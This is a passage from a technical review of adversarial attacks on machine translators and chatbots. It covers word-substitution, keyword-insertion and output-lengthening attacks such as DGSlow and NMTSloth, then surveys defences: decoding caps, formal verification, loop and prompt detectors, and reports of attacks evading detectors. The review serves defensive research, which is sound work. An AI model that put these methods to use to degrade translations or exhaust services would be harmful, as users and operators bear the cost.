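The kNN attack is the closest of the three to ordinary word substitution, and its average was below 1 in all 12 combinations of model and language. Restricting the attack to similar words preserved a little more of the source but reduced the damage by much more. Only CharSwap's average was consistently above 1.

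However, chrF favours misspellings, because swapping two letters leaves most runs of characters intact, while a perfect synonym may share none with the original word. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that, by METEOR, kNN's Czech and German source sentences were closer to the originals than CharSwap's. chrF also correlated least with the human ratings for CharSwap, at 0.38 compared with 0.61 for kNN. So the table probably exaggerates the advantage of misspellings over word substitution.

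The same formula can score keyword attacks if the similarity scores account for the keyword. The damage score would depend on whether the keyword appears in the translation, and the source score on whether the keyword's equivalent is absent from the source. An attack that put "sleep" in the translation by writing "sleeping" in the source would then score lower.

### Changing only the goal or only the search

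Wu and colleagues ran white-box TextFooler with two goals, and it often removed a word but almost never inserted one. This is the clearest evidence that an attack's success depends on its goal. The search method also matters, since the success rates of their five attacks differed widely under the stricter removal test.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a different control in its tests on decoder-only language models. It compares substitutions chosen with gradients against random tokens at the same positions, so any difference in damage comes from the choice of replacement. Comparisons between attacks on translators rarely include this control.

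Chen and colleagues compared NMTSloth with methods that find translation errors, which differ from it in both goal and search method. Feng and colleagues later succeeded with random tokens, which suggests that the difference in goal accounted for most of the gap in output length.

### DGSlow, an attack with two goals

*White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares a length attack with several word-substitution attacks on the same chatbots. Each chatbot receives a persona (a few sentences about the character it plays), the earlier conversation and the latest message. The attacker can change only the latest message, which limits how much a small edit can do. Li and colleagues noticed that longer replies tended to be less relevant, so they designed their attack, DGSlow, to make replies both longer and less accurate.

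For accuracy, DGSlow lowers the log-probability of a reference reply $r_1,r_2,\dots$ from the dataset. For length, it lowers the end token's logit relative to the probability-weighted average logit, as the captioning attack NICGSlowDown does:

$$L_{\text{acc}}=\sum_t \log p(r_t),\qquad L_{\text{eos}}=\sum_t\Big(z_t^{(\text{eos})}-\sum_y p_t(y)\,z_t^{(y)}\Big).$$

It adds a penalty to the length loss when the similarity between the original and altered messages falls below 0.7.

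The gradients of the two losses can point in different directions, and the larger one would dominate a simple sum. DGSlow therefore finds the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest norm. Suppose the accuracy gradient is $(2,0)$ and the length gradient is $(0,1)$. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the average is $(0.4,0.8)$. A small step against this average lowers both losses by the same amount, even though one gradient is twice as large. But DGSlow uses the average only to rank the words of the message, not to take this step, so editing the text isn't guaranteed to lower both losses.

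The ranking averages the combined gradient over the numbers in each word's embedding. Positive and negative values can cancel, the same weakness as in NMTSloth's ranking. BERT then suggests 50 replacements for a word, and a dictionary check removes antonyms. DGSlow also discards a message if it fails a grammar check or its similarity to the original is 0.7 or lower. It scores the remaining messages by

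$$\text{fitness}=\frac{\text{number of tokens in the reply}}{\sum_t p(r_t)}$$

and keeps two of them for the next round. There are at most five rounds, so it changes no more than five words.

Li and colleagues call the search adaptive because it can switch from keeping the fittest messages to keeping random ones, which should help it escape from a dead end. It switches when

$$\frac{t-1}{T-1}\,e^{q-1}>0.5,$$

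where $t$ is the round, $T=5$ is the number of rounds and $q$ is the average similarity of the surviving messages to the original. Every surviving message has a similarity above 0.7, so the left side can't exceed 0.5 in round 3 and can't be below 0.55 in round 4. With these settings, the search is always greedy for three rounds and random for two, whatever the quality of the messages.

### Results on four dialogue datasets

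The experiments use 100 conversations from each of four datasets: Blended Skill Talk, PersonaChat, ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues. The chatbots are small versions of DialoGPT, BART and T5, with 60 to 139 million parameters. DialoGPT is decoder-only, and the other two are sequence-to-sequence models.

Li and colleagues gave four baselines the accuracy goal and used NMTSloth as the length baseline. FD replaces words using gradients, while HotFlip and TextBugger replace words or characters. *TextAttack*'s version of TextBugger tries five similar words, randomly inserts and deletes characters, swaps neighbouring letters, and substitutes characters that look alike. UAT inserts text instead of replacing words, so it isn't strictly a word-substitution attack.

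The table shows the results averaged over the three chatbots. Each cell gives the reply length in tokens, BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, the success rate, and the similarity between the original and altered messages.

| Attack | Blended Skill Talk | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 / 14.2 | 14.0 / 18.3 | 12.1 / 11.8 | 14.8 / 8.3 |
| FD | 16.0 / 13.3 / 27% / 0.86 | 16.3 / 16.4 / 39% / 0.80 | 14.0 / 11.1 / 25% / 0.85 | 17.1 / 7.7 / 40% / 0.77 |
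| HotFlip | 16.0 / 13.3 / 24% / 0.87 | 16.9 / 16.0 / 53% / 0.79 | 14.6 / 11.2 / 31% / 0.84 | 18.8 / 7.5 / 49% / 0.76 |
| TextBugger | 15.7 / 13.5 / 28% / 0.88 | 16.9 / 15.9 / 48% / 0.83 | 13.5 / 11.1 / 34% / 0.85 | 18.0 / 7.4 / 53% / 0.83 |
| UAT | 17.2 / 13.1 / 31% / 0.91 | 15.0 / 16.2 / 50% / 0.86 | 14.3 / 10.9 / 36% / 0.84 | 17.8 / 7.4 / 49% / 0.86 |
| NMTSloth | 24.4 / 10.8 / 49% / 0.82 | 27.2 / 11.4 / 83% / 0.65 | 21.7 / 9.7 / 55% / 0.73 | 29.9 / 6.0 / 81% / 0.82 |
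| DGSlow | 25.9 / 8.9 / 59% / 0.92 | 29.9 / 11.3 / 86% / 0.87 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 58% / 0.85 | 32.6 / 5.7 / 87% / 0.88 |

DGSlow roughly doubled the length of the replies, and NMTSloth increased it by 84%. The four accuracy attacks increased it by 13% to 19%. DGSlow also had the highest average success rate on every dataset while keeping the messages at least as similar to the originals as nearly every other attack did.

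To succeed, an attack must keep similarity above 0.7 and lower the average of BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L (a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order) by any amount. The test has no condition on length, so DGSlow and NMTSloth outperform the accuracy attacks at reducing accuracy, which is the goal of those attacks.

NMTSloth's success rates don't quite fit this definition. Against BART on PersonaChat, it reportedly succeeded on 95.69% of messages, but its average similarity was 0.58. If that many messages had a similarity above 0.7, the average couldn't be below 0.62. The success rate may include messages that failed the similarity rule, in which case DGSlow's lead over NMTSloth is larger than it looks.

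The samples may also be small. All six success rates for BART on EmpatheticDialogues equal a whole number of successes out of 61, after rounding, so DGSlow's 98.36% probably means 60 successes, compared with 53 for NMTSloth. The gap between the length attacks and the accuracy attacks is large enough to be convincing even with small samples, but the gap between DGSlow and NMTSloth is often only a few percentage points.

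### The length goal and the search

The ablations measure DGSlow's success rate on BART with some of its parts removed. Without the combined gradient, the attack ranks words by the length gradient alone. Without the combined fitness, it scores messages by the length of the reply.

| Ranking of words | Choice of messages | Blended Skill Talk | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
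| Length | Random | 30.29% | 61.21% | 30.87% | 52.46% |
| Length | Greedy, longest reply | 46.29% | 85.69% | 48.99% | 86.89% |
| Length | Adaptive, longest reply | 46.33% | 88.34% | 50.68% | 89.51% |
| Length | Adaptive, both goals | 48.33% | 90.16% | 49.65% | 90.25% |
| Both goals | Adaptive, longest reply | 46.29% | 92.24% | 52.39% | 92.38% |
| Both goals | Adaptive, both goals | 48.00% | 96.55% | 56.61% | 98.36% |

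With random choice, the average over the four datasets was 44%, about the same as with UAT and slightly below TextBugger (48%). Ranking the words by their effect on length therefore gave no visible advantage. Keeping the messages with the longest replies raised the average to 67%. The adaptive search added less than two points, and adding the accuracy goal to both the ranking and the fitness score added about six points.

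Most of DGSlow's lead over the accuracy attacks thus comes from picking messages by reply length. But the ablations don't show that length is a better goal than accuracy, because every version keeps a length goal in some part of the attack. None of them runs the same greedy search but picks the messages that make the reference reply least probable, which might also do far better than random choice.

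In a separate test, enlarging DGSlow's search by keeping five messages per round instead of one raised its success rate slightly, from 46.98% to 49.32%.

### Longer replies and overlap scores

Extra words can lower BLEU by themselves, because they make the output longer without adding matches. Suppose a ten-word reply shares six words with a ten-word reference. If the chatbot adds ten more words that match nothing, the share of matching single words falls from 0.6 to 0.3, although the original ten words are still there. The shares of matching longer word sequences also fall by about half.

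Other scores also depend on how much of the reference the output covers, which extra words can't reduce. A score that weights the two shares equally, as ROUGE-L often does, would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in this example. METEOR usually gives coverage nine times the weight, so it would fall only to 0.55. Li and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The table gives the change in each score, averaged over all 12 combinations of chatbot and dataset.

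| Attack | Length | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD | +13% | −8% | −5% | −4% |
| HotFlip | +19% | −9% | −6% | −4% |
| TextBugger | +15% | −9% | −6% | −2% |
| UAT | +15% | −9% | −4% | 0% |
| NMTSloth | +84% | −28% | −16% | −3% |
| DGSlow | +103% | −34% | −24% | −10% |

NMTSloth lowered BLEU about three times as much as the word-substitution attacks did, but it lowered METEOR no more than FD or HotFlip. Extra length could explain NMTSloth's entire fall in BLEU, because making a reply 84% longer without adding any matches would lower BLEU by about 46%. It could also explain the smaller falls for the four accuracy attacks. DGSlow's 10% fall in METEOR is better evidence of worse replies, and it suggests that adding an accuracy goal does more than lengthen the text.

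The most striking case is BART on PersonaChat, where DGSlow made replies 2.3 times as long, with a success rate of 96.55%. BLEU fell from 18.12 to 9.32, but METEOR rose from 28.81 to 29.76. The longer replies, lower BLEU and high success rate largely reflect one effect rather than separate achievements.

The choice of score can even reverse the verdict under Michel and colleagues' test. DGSlow's messages had an average similarity of 0.88 to the originals. Adding the fall in BLEU gives $0.88+0.34=1.22$, a success, while adding the fall in METEOR gives 0.98, a narrow failure. With BLEU, the four accuracy attacks get 0.90 to 0.96. (These sums use averages and a sentence encoder's similarity score, so they are approximate.)

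A lower score may not mean a worse reply, because a message in a conversation can have many good answers. In one published example, a user explains how to cook salmon. DialoGPT's original output was a reply about not being a big fish fan. After DGSlow changed "Sear" to "Cook" and "some" to "little", the output became a question about what the user liked for side dishes, with a mention of asparagus. The second reply is arguably better, though Li and colleagues present it as lengthy and irrelevant.

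Translation has the same problem when outputs get very long. A correct translation followed by a repetition loop like those Wang and colleagues found would have a BLEU score near zero, although a reader could still use the correct part. Even chrF, which favours coverage of the reference, would drop sharply if the output ran to 512 tokens. Scoring only coverage would separate lost content from added text.

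### Translators that "stand strong"

In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) attacked Marian's English–Russian model and mBART-50. Their main comparison covers three kinds of attack. They conclude that modern translation models are only slightly vulnerable, which is surprising because other studies report success rates above 50% on the same families of models.

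The gradient attack replaces tokens with others that are close in the embedding space. It changes each position at most once and doesn't change stop words or punctuation. BLEUER trains extra layers to predict BLEU from the encoder's output, which gives the attack a gradient for lowering BLEU directly. The synthetic attack makes random typing errors and swaps words or letters.

Burnyshev and colleagues measure how similar the altered source is to the original, and how similar the two translations are. If both similarities fall equally, the translator has simply translated a different sentence. The table gives the source similarity minus the translation similarity for each attack's best settings. Paraphrase similarity and BERTScore compare embeddings, while the other scores count overlaps.

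| Attack | BLEU | chrF | METEOR | Paraphrase similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Gradient | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| BLEUER | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

These gaps can be converted into Michel and colleagues' score, $S$. If the original machine translation replaces the human one, $s(y,y_M)=1$, so $S$ equals 1 plus the gap. By chrF, the gradient attack scores 1.13 and the typing errors 1.25, so both pass the test. By the embedding scores, the gaps are close to zero, so the translations kept about as much meaning as the altered sources did. The main conclusion is based on the embedding scores and the small size of the other gaps.

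Some of the printed examples support that conclusion. When the gradient attack changed "gallon" to "ormoneon", the translation model produced the Russian word for "hormone", which is a sensible guess. When the synthetic attack scrambled nearly every word of the sentence, the model mostly copied the scrambled text. Both outputs changed a lot, but neither is clearly a translation error.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues' TransFool also attacked Marian and mBART50, with success rates of 57.5% to 73.8%. An attack counts as successful if BLEU falls by half, which can happen after a few words change. On the same sentences, chrF fell by only 22% to 31%. The sum of the average source similarity and the fall in chrF is 1.05 to 1.19 for TransFool, 0.96 to 1.04 for kNN and 0.86 to 0.98 for the adapted *Seq2Sick*. TransFool's scores are close to those of Burnyshev and colleagues' attacks, so the two studies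 differ more in how they describe the damage than in how much they found. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) reports a similar attack that halves BLEU on average while keeping source similarity above 0.85.

Burnyshev and colleagues didn't run TransFool or *Seq2Sick*, so a better search might do more damage than they found. They also don't publish success rates for the attacks they did run. They attribute the robustness to model design and very large training sets, but didn't test either explanation. The high success rates of keyword attacks don't contradict their findings, because a single unwanted word can appear in a translation that is otherwise nearly unchanged.

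Newer translators resist typing errors far better than Marian does. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of the source words and estimated how much quality each model would lose if every word had an error. From English to French, OPUS, a Marian model, would lose 71 COMET points, compared with 22 for NLLB, 19 for the language model Tower and 4 for GPT-3.5. All four scored within about one point of each other on clean text. Neither size nor training on many languages fully explains the difference, since one multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as OPUS.

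Character edits were the strongest attacks in both Michel and colleagues' and Burnyshev and colleagues' experiments, so their results probably overstate what the same edits would do to newer translation models. But Peters and Martins added errors at random, and an attacker who searches for the most damaging ones could do more harm. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that current models also lose performance when the wording of their prompts changes, commercial models about as much as open ones, but it doesn't test translation or attacks found by search.

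### The attacks side by side

The table lists the measured effects. The dialogue figures are averages of Li and colleagues' results, and the rest come from the translation studies. A dagger (†) marks cells where no study measured both the attack and a word-substitution attack on the same model and inputs.

| Attack and goal | Typical edits | Effect on length | Effect on quality | Meaning kept | Access needed |
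|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution: lower quality or change a label | Similar words in place of the most influential ones | Translation: −8% to +12%. Dialogue: +13% to +19% | Translation, kNN: chrF −15% to −21%. Dialogue: BLEU −8% to −9%, METEOR 0% to −4% | Dialogue: similarity 0.82 to 0.87 | Outputs or scores; some versions use gradients |
| Non-overlapping: change every position | 2 to 4 words | Translation: −6% to +12% | † | † | Gradients; outputs only in *TextAttack*'s version |
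| Keyword: insert chosen words | About 2 words for one keyword, 5 to 9 for three | † | BLEU −20% to −28% for "guerre" † | Similarity 0.73 to 0.83 for "guerre" † | Gradients |
| Word removal: lose the translation of a chosen word | 5% to 15% of tokens | † | † | People judged 34% of TWGA's sentences meaningful, and 30% of TextFooler's | Gradients |
| Output-lengthening: delay the end token | 1 to 3 words or characters | Translation, one token edit: +25% to +2,698%. Dialogue: +84% | Translation: †. Dialogue: BLEU −28%, METEOR −3% | Translation: †. Dialogue: similarity 0.76 | Gradients, or outputs only |
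| DGSlow: longer and less accurate replies | Up to 5 words | Dialogue: +103% | Dialogue: BLEU −34%, METEOR −10% | Dialogue: similarity 0.88 | Gradients |

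## Defences against length and keyword attacks

The simplest defence against a length attack is a lower decoding limit. This works without detecting the attack because it caps the length of every output, but it also cuts off correct translations that are longer than the limit.

Feng and colleagues reject this defence as impractical because a limit of 42 would cut off about half of the Chinese–Russian translations in the United Nations collection. But 42 is an extreme choice. The longest of those translations has a length of 180, so a limit of 180 would have cut off none of them, and it would still have stopped a runaway output almost two thirds sooner than a limit of 512. (If these lengths are in words, the limit has to be somewhat higher, because many models count pieces of words.)

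A fixed limit of 180 tokens still lets an attacker make a short translation much longer, such as 18 times longer if it has ten tokens. A relative cap, which sets a maximum number of output tokens per input token, treats short and long sentences alike. The ratios of output to input length in the same collection show the drawbacks of such a cap. The growth figures in the table are for a sentence with the median ratio.

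| Languages | Median ratio | Cap that cuts off 10% of translations | Greatest growth under that cap | Cap that cuts off none | Greatest growth under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.3 times | 3.00 | 2.7 times |
| Chinese–English | 1.83 | 3.00 | 1.6 times | 8.26 | 4.5 times |
| Chinese–Russian | 2.25 | 5.00 | 2.2 times | 13.75 | 6.1 times |

A ten-token Chinese sentence normally becomes about 18 tokens of English. With a decoding limit of 512 tokens, an attack can make the translation 28 times as long. Capping the output at 8.26 tokens per input token stops it at 82 tokens, and lowering the cap to 3 stops it at 30. However, the lower cap also cuts the end off one in ten ordinary translations.

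The cap has to suit the languages being translated. Three output tokens per input token is enough for every French–English pair in the collection but too few for at least a tenth of the Chinese–Russian ones. Some of the highest ratios may come from misaligned sentence pairs, in which case a tighter cap would do little harm. A relative cap also needs a fixed limit, since an attacker could otherwise get longer outputs by sending longer inputs.

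Chatbot output is harder to cap because a short question can need a long answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Loop*, found that over 99.7% of the responses in a collection of real chatbot conversations were shorter than 2,000 tokens, and about 78% were shorter than 400. A limit of 2,000 would therefore have cut off very few of these responses, but an attack could still have made most of them at least five times longer. Reasoning models need far more tokens. The averages reported for the ReasoningBomb attack imply that ordinary queries took roughly 2,700 to 3,100 tokens on average, so the same limit would cut off many normal responses.

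### Work going in and results coming out

A cap saves computation only if it applies before the work is done. Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit what enters an expensive stage, from emission caps, which limit what leaves it. In their main example, an object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a later stage compares them and discards duplicates. Lowering the maximum number of final boxes from 300 to 10 cut the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But the software applied this limit after comparing all the boxes, so the result doesn't show that the comparison took less time.

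In text generation, a cap on output length also caps the decoder's computation if it is applied during decoding, because each output token takes one decoder step. Stopping the model at 200 tokens avoids computing any more, but letting it finish and then showing only the first 200 saves no computation. Likewise, limiting the length of a reasoning model's visible answer doesn't limit the computation used for its hidden reasoning.

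An output limit doesn't restrict the computation needed to read the input, so input length needs its own limit. Neither limit controls the total computation used by many requests or by an agent that calls its tools repeatedly. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within every local cap and still overload the whole system.

Limiting total work can cause a server to refuse many honest users' requests. In one surveyed system, small devices send difficult inputs to a shared server. During a flood of requests from fake identities, a limit on all work from unverified users cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the server also refused 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%. This system doesn't generate text, but a translation service open to anonymous users would face the same trade-off between delays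 and refusals.

Other controls encourage short outputs but do not set a maximum length. Telling a model to reason concisely shortened its responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights, shortened reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens. Both results come from ordinary questions, not attacks, and an attacker may be able to override the instruction to be concise.

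*PD3F* (2025) describes a defence that schedules incoming requests and stops excessive outputs early. Gu and colleagues tested it on six models against three types of attack, and report that it increased the number of requests a system under attack could handle by up to 500%.

### Proving that the output will end

A decoding limit guarantees that generation stops, but the output may be incomplete. Formal verification is meant to provide a stronger guarantee, that the model will output the end token before reaching that limit for every permitted input.

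Wang and colleagues turn this question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $d_t$ be the end token's lead at step $t$, as before, and let $S$ be the set of permitted inputs. To check a maximum length of $\hat K$, they solve

$$\max_{x\in S}\;\min_{1\le t\le \hat K}\;(-d_t).$$

If the answer is positive, the solver has found a successful attack, which is a permitted input that makes some other token score higher than the end token at each of the first $\hat K$ steps. No such input exists if the answer is negative.

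The difficulty is that greedy decoding picks the highest logit and feeds the chosen token back in, which is not a linear operation. The method therefore gives each token $y$ a variable $\delta_y$ that must be 0 or 1, and requires

$$z_{\max}\ge z^{(y)},\qquad z_{\max}\le z^{(y)}+(u-l_y)(1-\delta_y),\qquad \sum_y\delta_y=1,$$

where $l_y$ is a lower bound on the token's logit and $u$ is an upper bound on all the logits. Suppose there are two tokens, A with a logit of 2 and B with a logit of 3, and all logits lie between 0 and 5. Setting $\delta_A=1$ would require $z_{\max}$ to be at most 2 and at least 3, which is impossible. Setting $\delta_B=1$ gives $z_{\max}=3$, and the upper limit for A becomes a harmless 7. The only solution is the token that greedy decoding would pick. Its embedding is $\sum_y\delta_y\,\mathrm{emb}_y$, which is linear, so the program can pass it to the next step.

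They tested the method on their digit-reading model, which has a four-layer image encoder and a recurrent decoder with only 32 hidden units. With 30 minutes per image, the solver proved that no attack could lengthen the output when the permitted pixel changes were small. For larger changes it often ran out of time, leaving many images neither proved safe nor shown to be vulnerable.

A translator would be much harder to verify than the digit model. The decoding constraints need one integer variable per vocabulary token per step, so the digit model needs 44 for ten digits and an end token over four steps. The translator that Wang and colleagues attacked has an input vocabulary of 36,548 tokens. If its output vocabulary is about as large, 100 steps would need more than 3.6 million variables. The digit model also uses only units that output either their input or zero, which linear constraints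 can describe exactly. The translator's LSTM gates and attention multiply variable quantities together, so linear constraints could only approximate them.

Text inputs add another difficulty because the proofs succeeded for tiny changes to pixels, while replacing a word can change the embedding by a large amount. *SpectralGuard* (2026) lists discrete inputs and the exponential number of possible outputs among the main obstacles to certified guarantees for language models.

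### Detecting attacks

A detector can leave long legitimate outputs alone, but only if it can tell them apart from attacks. Feng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of each model they attacked, using 1,000 original sentences and 1,000 altered ones for each type of edit. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy was close to 100% in most tests and 83.65% in the worst, and the detector added at most 1% to the resources needed to produce an ordinary output.

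These results may be weak evidence that the detector recognises inputs that lengthen the output. It was 100% accurate on white-box structure edits against the FairSeq translator, although those edits lengthened the output by only 19% on average. It had probably learned to recognise the edits rather than the slowdown. If so, it might block a user's harmless typing error and miss an attack that edits text differently. A better test would include sentences with similar edits that don't lengthen the output.

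Yu and colleagues' detector checks for repetition while the model is writing. It compares the model's internal activations at each token with those at every other token. The highest similarity is usually around 0.85 in normal text and rises above 0.95 in a loop. Checks start after 400 tokens and take 0.36 milliseconds each. If the decoding limit is 2,000 tokens, stopping a loop at the first check saves 80% of them.

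Averaged over six open models, the detector was 95.24% accurate, with a false positive rate of 2.59%. Despite these averages, its results on some models were weak. On Llama2-13B, it caught only half of the loops but was still 95.18% accurate. The published figures imply that loops made up just under 10% of that test set, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been about 90% accurate. The detector also can't catch attacks that produce long text without repetition, such as the self-questioning or decoy problems described earlier.

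A simpler defence against loops is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. Yu and colleagues report that loops remained fairly easy to trigger with the default penalties on.

Other detectors examine the prompt before the model starts generating. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with a database of known attacks, searches it for known attack strings, and then asks a language model to judge the prompts that remain. When an attack gets through, the system adds it to the database and revises the judge's instructions. The table shows F1 scores on Llama 2. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

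| Attack | Type of prompt | Perplexity filter | Language model alone | *SHIELD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent text | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| GCG-DoS | Nonsense | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |
| RL-GOAL | Nonsense | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |

The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it works well on nonsense but fails on fluent prompts. It would probably catch "Anmeldung aspects ICEcat" but miss NMTSloth's more natural word replacements. It also did slightly better than *SHIELD* on EOGen, although Sivaroopan and colleagues claim that *SHIELD* scored highest throughout.

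*SHIELD*'s three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. It rejects an attack that resembles a known one at an early stage, but a legitimate prompt has to pass all three, which takes about 1.8 seconds. That is twice as long as the public translator took to translate the unaltered German sentence in Chen and colleagues' example. Such a detector makes more sense for long chatbot answers than for single sentences.

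A defence that scores well against known attacks may still fail against new ones. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb's prompts evaded detectors 99.8% of the time when the detectors examined the input, 98.7% when they examined the output, and 98.4% when they examined both. The table of those results does not include *SHIELD*, and Sivaroopan and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem.

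Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an adaptive latency attacker. They describe one related test on images, in which attackers who took account of simple preprocessing steps, such as compression and added noise, defeated all twelve steps tested. A decoding limit is less vulnerable to adaptive attacks because knowing the limit doesn't help an attacker exceed it.

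### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data, paired with the correct outputs. Wang and colleagues left adversarial training against output-length attacks to future work. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) proposes fine-tuning reasoning models to produce shorter reasoning when a prompt resembles an attack.

The closest measurement in Gu and colleagues' survey comes from a text classifier that can output its answer from an early layer if its confidence is high enough. An attack pushed the average stopping point to layer 11.49. Training on sentences in which about 20% of the words had been swapped or replaced with synonyms brought it back to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than for normal inputs, but accuracy on normal inputs fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. The classifier doesn't generate an end token, so this is only indirect evidence about translation models.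 A translation model trained this way might also learn to stop too early and cut correct translations short.

### Checking for unwanted keywords

Length limits and loop detectors don't help against keyword attacks, because the output usually has a normal length. A defence has to detect that the translation doesn't match the source.

One option is to translate the output back and compare it with the input. If a policeman "helps" protesters in the source but the German translation uses "verhaftet", the back-translation should contain "arrests". The check requires a second translation, and it can raise false alarms when the back-translation of a correct output is worded differently from the input. It would not flag invalid successes such as the attack that added "dog" to the sentence about the swimmers, because a back-translation containing "dog" would match the altered input.

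A defender can also compare translations from two systems, but this works only if they make different mistakes. TransFool succeeded against mBART50 using gradients from Marian, which suggests that two translation systems may share weaknesses. That test measured the loss of quality, so it doesn't show whether both systems would insert the same wrong word. An attacker who knew about the comparison could search for an input that fools both.

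A perplexity filter would work better against two-keyword attacks than against one-keyword attacks. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, one-keyword attacks raised average perplexity only to 160. Many ordinary sentences probably score higher than that, so a filter strict enough to stop most one-keyword attacks would also reject a lot of normal text.

Wu and colleagues' dictionary method could also help detect attacks, although they used it to score them. It would flag any word in the translation that has no listed equivalent in the source. Free translations and gaps in the dictionary would cause false alarms. An attacker could avoid detection by adding the keyword's equivalent to the source, but the keyword would then usually belong in the translation.
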